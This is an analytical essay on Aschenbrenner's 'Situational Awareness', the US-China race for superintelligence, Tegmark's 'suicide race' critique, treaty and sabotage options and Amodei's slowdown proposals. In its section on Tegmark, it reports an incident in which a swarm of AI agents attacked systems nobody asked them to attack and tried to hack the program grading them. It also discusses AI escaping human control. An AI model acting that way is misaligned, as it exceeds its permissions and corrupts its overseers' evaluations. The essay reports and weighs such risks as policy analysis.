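# Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and the dispute over democratic AI hegemony

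## Why Aschenbrenner says the free world must reach superintelligence first

*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page essay on artificial intelligence and world politics that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. He argues that AI much smarter than any human will probably exist by about 2030, that the state leading in it will be able to overpower every other, and that the United States and its democratic allies must therefore build it before China does. Mateusz, who studied the case for such a race at the research group Convergence Analysis, counts the essay as one of the two documents that did most to spread that case. Some critics reply that nobody can win the race safely, while others doubt that the winner could rightfully hold the resulting power.

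Aschenbrenner, who comes from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and the two sides disagree about why (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). The company's official reason was that he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI. He thought the real cause was an earlier memo in which he called the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". A company spokesperson denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

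Aschenbrenner's forecast begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. He extrapolated his dates from past trends. By his estimate, OpenAI's models had advanced from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student in four years. Another jump of that size, he argued, would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 (quoted in Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*). Companies could then run vast numbers of these artificial researchers to build better ones. He expects this feedback to produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from AGI to superintelligence (AI much smarter than the smartest humans). In *Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter, he predicted superintelligence "before the decade is out", but added that he had almost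 certainly got important parts of the story wrong.

The 2027 date has not yet come, and AGI in this sense has not arrived. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Aschenbrenner has not retreated from his prediction. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reported a letter to his investors, dated 24 November 2026, that gives 2028 as the year for superintelligence.

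Aschenbrenner stands to gain if people believe his forecast, because alongside the essay he started a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, that bets on AI. According to the letter, the fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. Its bets now include Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Early critics noticed this financial interest. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that leaders who think an existential contest is three years off can justify almost anything to win it. That warning still applies, although much of Kannegieter's technical evidence, such as a 43 percent top score on a set of abstract puzzles, is now out of date.

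### Decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner grants that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. He thinks superintelligence is different because it would speed up work on every other weapon. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, to work day and night and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. An army might go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later. This would give the leading country a decisive advantage, meaning it could defeat any rival's armed forces, including its nuclear deterrent, with little loss to itself.

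Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of how a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, so an attacker would normally have needed three or five times as many troops. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, early stealth and tank sights that worked through darkness and dust. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage.

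Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but a state that has them can deter an attacker with stronger conventional forces. Aschenbrenner therefore also has to show that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile land launchers, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage warheads before launch. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, he thinks a lead of only months might suffice, since the first superintelligences could cripple a pre-superintelligence military by hacking alone.

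### A dictatorship without an end

Aschenbrenner's second argument is that superintelligence would be especially dangerous in a dictator's hands. Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse, defect or stage a coup. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would remove this need. A ruler could command robotic soldiers and police that obey without fail, and use loyal AI systems to examine each citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. Such a dictatorship could become the first to last permanently, because the usual ways in which these regimes end would all be gone.

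Aschenbrenner bases his case on uncertainty about values, not on the superiority of Western ones. He says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and so he trusts arrangements that let people experiment, compete and correct their errors. This is a better argument than the patriotic one, since a reader can accept it without thinking that Americans are wiser than anyone else. It is also more demanding, because it rules out any order that nobody can undo, whoever sets it up. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with superintelligence would feel a "terrible temptation" to lock in their own plan. His safeguard on the American side is a hope that the country's constitutional tradition will hold.

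Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He points to its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and pervasive surveillance, and concludes that relying on its restraint would be reckless. That conclusion requires only a fair chance that the Party would misuse the power superintelligence gave it, which is not hard to accept. The argument therefore depends mostly on his claim that superintelligence would confer such power.

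### The healthy lead

Aschenbrenner thinks the free world needs more than a narrow lead. He takes seriously the danger that AI systems smarter than people will escape human control, and he expects that danger to be greatest in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when each generation of systems arrives before anyone has understood the last. Developers might then need to pause for, say, six months, or shift much of their computing power from making the systems more capable to making them safe.

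Aschenbrenner argues that the free world needs a large enough lead to slow down for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country only two months ahead would end up four months behind. If he is right that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, that country might never catch up, so it would keep racing whether or not it was safe. He calls the larger margin a healthy lead, parts of which the leader could "cash in" for time to work on safety. He thinks a treaty would be too easy to break to secure that time. The physicist Max Tegmark, the best-known opponent of the race, denies that a lead makes it winnable at all.

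The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the leader knows the size of its lead. Governments have to judge a rival's secret programme from incomplete intelligence, and one that is 12 months ahead but fears it is only two months ahead will act as if its lead were two months. A lead also allows caution without requiring it, and the fear and ambition that produced the race will still push the leader to press on.

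### From a better model to a disarmed rival

The Gulf War comparison leaves out the stage in which a technological lead is turned into military equipment. In 1991 the coalition already had the equipment and crews trained to use it, but a newly finished AI model comes with neither. Aschenbrenner expects automated physical labour to fill this gap. AI solves robotics, robots build the factories that build more robots, and the economy grows by tens of percent a year. He allows that "many frictions" could slow this down. In a footnote he also describes an interval in which a country has superintelligence but not yet a sufficient physical advantage, and in which its rivals would have every reason to attack its computing clusters. Those rivals would still have their nuclear weapons throughout the interval, and they would know that the leader was building a new arsenal.

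Hacking needs no factories, and there is some evidence that a lead in models quickly becomes a lead in attack. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The testers also used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on 20 of the flaws. That is a large difference between countries whose AI is supposedly months apart. Still, the simulated network had no active defenders, and K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts. Nobody has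 shown that a lead of this kind would grow into the ability to disable an army.

The weakest part of Aschenbrenner's argument is his claim that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. He supports it with Iran's attack on Israel, in which, by the figures he quotes, the defenders stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. That rate is excellent against conventional warheads, but if the missiles were nuclear, the three that got through could destroy three cities, which is not the "little cost" he describes. A disarming strike would have to find and disable submarines, launchers and command posts at nearly the same moment, without a full rehearsal, and the leading country would have to be confident of success beforehand. Meanwhile, the target could build more warheads, hide them better or prepare to fire at the first warning. Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors may all be possible,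 but he doesn't estimate how well they would work, and their possibility alone doesn't justify his verdict that "It would simply be no contest."

Mateusz thinks that advocates of the race treat the theoretical claim that some AI could give a superpower complete dominance as if it established the practical claim that the United States can build it soon enough to matter. Being much stronger has often not been enough for the United States, which failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and, after 2003, Iraq. These cases count against any plan to reorder other countries, but less against Aschenbrenner's narrower claim about destroying armed forces, which the United States did quite easily in both its wars with Iraq. Mateusz adds that if the practical claim is false, the race could end with two hostile powers in a nuclear standoff, each now also armed with AI.

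### Whether a lead would last

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a sustained, decisive lead in AI, because Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones and spend a fraction as much. Drexel recalls that many of the atomic bomb's developers expected an enduring American advantage, but it lasted only four years. Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead of months matters more during an intelligence explosion, and this is their central disagreement. At roughly the present pace, a follower seven months behind has slightly older models, but if AI research speeds up tenfold, the same gap amounts to almost six years of progress at the present rate.

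A more formal case for a lasting lead appears in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It sets war aside and looks only at growth. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that expand at the same rate keep their relative sizes for ever. But once AI and robots can do all the work, output buys more labour, which makes more output, and the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. Forethought models this as

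Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k sets the speed. Take one economy of size 2 and another of size 1, with k equal to 1. At t = 0.4 they have reached 10 and about 1.7, so a ratio of two to one has become six to one. At t = 0.49 they stand at 100 and about 2. No real economy follows the curve to infinity, but a modest head start can turn into overwhelming size without a shot.

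Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to pull away from the rest combined. The United States has about a quarter, but with its allies it already has more than half. A country's share can also grow, and Forethought notes that Britain's rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. No country is self-sufficient, though a bloc in the middle of explosive growth might accept a brief loss from cutting its trade ties.

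Forethought finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Followers have always grown fast by adopting what leaders had to invent, and a leader's own companies will compete to sell its technology abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most plausible way to do this is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips. This conclusion supports Aschenbrenner, provided that the country that reaches superintelligence first also keeps others from learning how.

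### The lead in late 2026

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found a similar gap when it tested a leading Chinese model in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

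Other reports make the gap look smaller. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat the top American models in one set of coding tests, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the gap had closed. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. These figures can all be true, because a model may score 3 percent below the leader on a test that the leader passed half a year earlier, and K3 did much worse at cyberattack than at coding. By late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls were possibly widening the gap to as much as nine months.

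A lead of seven or eight months is much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wants, and by Epoch's figures the United States has not had a two-year lead at any point since 2023. His six-month safety pause would use up nearly all of those seven or eight months. The estimates are based on models that outsiders can test, so a large secret advance by either side would make them wrong.

China would also be hard to eliminate as a competitor. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese firms that build competitive models. One is the food-delivery company Meituan, whose LongCat 2.0 was trained entirely on Chinese chips and reached the top three on a marketplace for AI models. Aschenbrenner had already argued in 2024, when many thought export controls had ended China's chances, that its own chips would be good enough.

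In 2024 Aschenbrenner feared theft most. He warned that unless American laboratories tightened their security, they would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, and perhaps also the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of taking "capabilities worth billions" from American models since 2024. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, the companies allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk and trained their own models on the answers, a technique known as distillation. China's foreign ministry called the charge "groundless". Some analysts instead attribute China's progress to its engineers, who had fewer chips and found much more efficient ways to do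 the central calculation in a language model, though both explanations may be true.

If the agencies are right, Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that Chinese companies would soon draw heavily on American work. But he was worried about spies and hackers, and distillation requires neither. It uses the product that the laboratories sell, so the locked-down facilities he called for would not stop it. The laboratories would have to turn away customers and lose revenue that helps fund the lead.

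## Whether a race to superintelligence can be won safely

Four months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar plan, which he called the entente strategy, in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would gain the lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that supported its effort to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining opponents would find it better to take the same bargain than to fight "a superior foe". Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell.

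Aschenbrenner proposes much the same bargain. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he would have it offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting limits on dangerous uses. Both plans require the coalition to build superintelligence quickly and still control it. The best-known argument that it could not is Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a direct reply to Amodei.

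### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark argues that if the West races for AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and each side will cut corners on safety to finish first. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it or give it goals that match people's interests. The result would be loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this contest a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either one finishes.

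Some evidence suggests that racers provoke each other. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own work within a year. Liu carries on because he thinks other companies would build the same models without him, leaving him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". But Liu is writing about companies, and by his logic one racer's restraint changes nothing. Aschenbrenner thinks much the same of governments, and expects Beijing to mount an all-out effort once it sees what AI is worth. If he is right, Western restraint alone would not prevent a Chinese race.

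There is less disagreement about whether racing leads to cutting corners. Aschenbrenner himself expects the United States would race "no holds barred" if its lead were narrow. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori raised the same problem with a policy essay that Amodei published in June 2026. Amadori argued that a coalition of democracies chasing the lead would still be in a situation where everyone has to cut corners.

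Tegmark's argument that the race to AGI is a suicide race rather than an arms race depends on his claim that AGI will come before the means to control it. In 2024 he pointed out that forecasts of AGI had moved decades closer while research on control had fallen behind. Companies mostly trained their models not to say harmful things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. These points show that the problem was unsolved, but not that nobody could solve it in time. His view that a timely solution is "highly unlikely" rests on his own judgement as someone who has led safety research at MIT since 2017.

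Events since then have made his worry more concrete. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over much of the internet. The incident is good evidence that developers' control over today's agents is unreliable. It is weaker evidence about whether they could fix this with more time, and Amodei thinks they could.

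### Tool AI

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. They would hold back AGI until its makers could show that it was safe. Each country would set its own safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and AGI makers would have to quantify the risk. Tegmark would follow the example of jet engines, with a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour, and nuclear reactors, with a meltdown risk below 0.0001 percent per year. The rules would cover development as well as release, because an uncontrollable AGI could do harm before anyone sold it. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then align them and press other countries to follow.

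Engineers can give a failure rate for a jet engine because they have run many engines for many hours and know how the parts wear out. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a system smarter than its testers will behave differently after the test. Tegmark could reply that people shouldn't build a machine whose risk they cannot measure. In practice, his standard would work as a ban of unknown length, and he says waiting another couple of decades would be worth it.

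The comparison with medicines also leaves out the motive for racing. A country that approves an unsafe drug mostly harms its own patients and gains no power over its neighbours. A government that believes AGI would bring a decisive advantage has a reason to relax its standards, and no drug regulator has ever had that reason. The limits of tool AI could also be hard to define, since a program that helps engineers write code can help them build its successor.

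### A worked example

A simple game shows what each side has to believe. Two identical powers each choose whether to race for superintelligence or to refrain. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each side values winning with its AI under control at 10, mutual restraint at 5, a controlled win by its rival at −50 and loss of control at −100. If both race and keep control, each wins half the time. Let p₁ be the chance of loss of control when one side races, and p₂ the chance when both do. The average result for one side is then:

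- if it races alone: 10(1 − p₁) − 100p₁ = 10 − 110p₁
- if it refrains while its rival races: −50(1 − p₁) − 100p₁ = −50 − 50p₁
- if both race: −20(1 − p₂) − 100p₂ = −20 − 80p₂

| p₁ | p₂ | Rival refrains: race or refrain | Rival races: race or refrain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 7.8 or 5 | −44 or −51 | Always race |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −12 or 5 | −52 or −60 | Race only if the rival does |
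| 0.2 | 0.6 | −12 or 5 | −68 or −60 | Always refrain |

When racing alone carries a risk of only 2 percent, each side does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Both therefore race and get −44 each, although both would have got 5 by refraining. Only an enforceable agreement would help them. At 20 and 40 percent, each side prefers to refrain if it can trust the other to do the same, and inspections might provide that trust. At 20 and 60 percent, neither needs a treaty, because racing is a mistake even against a rival that races.

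Tegmark expects countries to hold back out of self-interest, which fits the last of these cases best. But he also says the Chinese government will answer a Western race with its own, which it would not do if it saw the risks that way. The two claims are compatible only if governments now underestimate the danger and would change course once they understood it, so his strategy depends on persuading them.

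The result also depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as loss of control would replace −50 with −100, and would then race if the rival did, at any risk short of certainty. Someone who chose −10 would refrain at risks of 20 and 40 percent even if the rival raced, because refraining would score −28 and racing −40. A commenter under Tegmark's essay identified this comparison as the crux. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he gives lasting authoritarianism 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it. The second figure is only a guess, but such a gap would explain how Amodei and Tegmark can both fear AI and disagree about the race.

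The game leaves out Aschenbrenner's healthy lead, because neither side starts ahead. Suppose instead that one side would win 90 percent of the races in which somebody keeps control. If p₂, the chance of losing control when both sides race, is 0.3, that side's payoff when both race improves from −44 to about −27. The remaining loss comes entirely from the risk of losing control. A lead therefore helps much more if the leader uses it to reduce p₂, which is what Aschenbrenner says he wants.

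### Breaking out of a treaty

If both sides would be better off refraining, the natural remedy is a treaty. Aschenbrenner thinks one would collapse because the advantage from secretly breaking it would be too great. He contrasts the nuclear arms control of the 1980s with disarmament to very low levels. The 1980s agreements cut American and Soviet arsenals substantially but left each side with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little. If every country had given up its nuclear weapons, however, the first to rebuild a handful could threaten all the others. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on superintelligence would resemble the second case, since a lead of mere months might be decisive and a secret programme could gain it.

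This is a serious argument, but it works only if the government that cheats expects to control what it builds. With the values in the game, breaking mutual restraint benefits a government only when p₁, the risk of losing control, is below about 4.5 percent. A government as worried about losing control as Aschenbrenner is might well decide not to cheat. But a treaty has to restrain even the most optimistic government that signs it, and one that put the risk at 2 percent would be tempted to cheat.

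Inspectors can address only the secrecy part of the breakout argument. Training a leading AI system takes many specialised chips, which few factories can make. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Developers would keep records that let inspectors check how the model was produced, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could gather a large hidden stock. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* suggests using decades of experience with arms control to design checks that work between rivals who have little trust in each other.

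Counting chips becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because each improvement reduces the number of chips a cheat would have to hide. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress. Inspections could also leak the secrets they are meant to check, and a treaty would require the United States to give up its lead. Still, inspectors only have to discover cheating early enough for other countries to respond, not make it impossible, so the response they would make matters a great deal.

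### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) suggest that if one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals should sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, go on to cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe that the major powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects. If so, a state would gain nothing from a bid for dominance, because its rivals would disable the project first.

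The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but a bid for dominance might look like ordinary research, especially if it relied on better algorithms in existing data centres. Rivals would have to agree on how much progress is too much, and an intelligence explosion could leave them only weeks to notice it. Sabotage might also achieve little. A developer can restore a damaged training run from a backup or spread the work over many sites, and a state that expects attacks has a strong reason to hide and harden its facilities. Repeated attacks could still cause enough delay to discourage a bid, but only if the attackers keep finding ways in.

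Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Aschenbrenner counts the temptation to make such attacks among the period's dangers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan or attack American interests if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. He writes that China could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". The threat of sabotage probably works best as support for a treaty with agreed limits, because without them each government would have to guess what would provoke an attack.

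### Amodei's slowdown

In 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to scale quickly, but by September 2026 he had decided that they must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons: the swarm incident, and a sharp acceleration in AI progress since about that summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the access of employees, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on their speed. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

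Amodei kept his view of China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slowed by more than that, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and could "militarily dominate democracies". He therefore asked Washington to keep chips and chip-making equipment from China and to act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation.

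The slowdown would therefore use up a healthy lead, as Aschenbrenner recommended, and it has the same problem as his plan. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Unless export controls considerably widen the American lead of seven or eight months, getting that time requires his most difficult proposal, which is for China to slow down as well.

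China's commerce ministry took Amodei's slowdown plan as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over it. A government can negotiate with a rival while restricting its supplies, and the restrictions may even give the government something to trade. But Amodei has not said which restrictions he would lift in exchange for a Chinese slowdown.

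American critics doubt other parts of the essay. Shultz writes that Amodei had no evidence for implying that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never defines a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories and robots. Bauschard also notes that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese government well enough to conquer democracies. Amodei does mention that China could lose control, so he is not contradicting himself. But the more likely that outcome is, the less a Chinese victory would resemble the dictatorship that the race is supposed to prevent. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all, and notes that Amodei's worries had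 not led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version, and it delayed the start of one large training run by six weeks. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He continued to support export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he backed three bills to restrain China.

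Using a forecasting model, Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland considers these figures very uncertain, but even if they are several times too low, the measures would not provide the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

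Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In the game, this is the policy of racing only if the other player does. Lifland asks more of the United States at the outset than Amodei does, but he says the first step should be a pause that the country can reverse. However, China might use the time to catch up while it negotiated.

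Amodei says a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that by staying in the lead, Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build superintelligence faster. He thinks this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of what the White House now calls super intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to create a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be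 serious enough to warrant using it. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After a further meeting in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

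Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", and the two governments have not agreed to limit how fast they build AI. Their talks could still make a later agreement easier. Inspectors would need shared ways of testing models, and a warning channel might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. These measures would matter most if each government would rather not race but doesn't trust the other to hold back. If either believes it can win the race at little risk, better communication will not persuade it to stop.

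## The Project: how a government effort would work and who would control it

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he also calls The Project. He does not expect private companies to finish the job, and he thinks leaving it to a San Francisco startup would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

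### From the first shocks to a secure site

Aschenbrenner expects a series of shocks to make Washington take AI seriously. AI would start to replace software engineers and other office workers, and then there would be a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories could have the same effect. He expects the mood to change around 2026 or 2027. He compares this to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP.

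In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leading laboratories then merge "voluntarily". His quotation marks suggest that the laboratories would have little choice. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, where they accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

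Aschenbrenner envisages an arrangement like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the laboratories, the large cloud companies and the government. The project would not require literal nationalisation. He notes that companies which make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one, so by that standard his scheme leaves a lot in private hands. The government would keep the military uses. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian versions, much as Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

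Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the government will step in whether or not anyone thinks it should. But he also recommends The Project, which he calls the only sane option, and wants it to start early so that officials have a couple of years to prepare. His forecast is also loosely defined. He can hardly be wrong if any close partnership with the Pentagon counts as The Project, but a merger of rival companies at a secure site is a bold, testable prediction.

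### The case for government control

Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security alone would justify a government project. He doubts that any private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights if it made the theft its first priority. The government could vet staff, bring in its intelligence agencies and guard data centres against attack. But it could do much of this without merging the companies, and secrets can leak from a government site too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Los Alamos, passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

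He also wants someone who can make safety decisions under pressure. He imagines a moment in the intelligence explosion when tests of the newest system are hard to interpret. Waiting three months before the next training run would be safer, but according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Regulators who take years to write standards could not keep up, and competing companies would each fear losing ground by waiting. A single project could wait, using up part of its lead, without worrying about an American rival.

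Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government would decide well, and the record so far gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 was a small step, but a company took it, while President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails. Merging the laboratories would help safety only if the people in charge were at least as cautious as the companies they replaced.

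His remaining argument is that no chief executive should have sole control of superintelligence, just as none commands nuclear weapons, because that person might be able to overthrow the US government. He prefers to rely on the constitution, the courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders, because these have restrained a heavily armed government for a very long time. He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He seems to mean November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

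### What Washington had done by December 2026

The idea of a national project had official support soon after the essay came out. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. But the commission can only recommend, and Congress has not set up such a programme.

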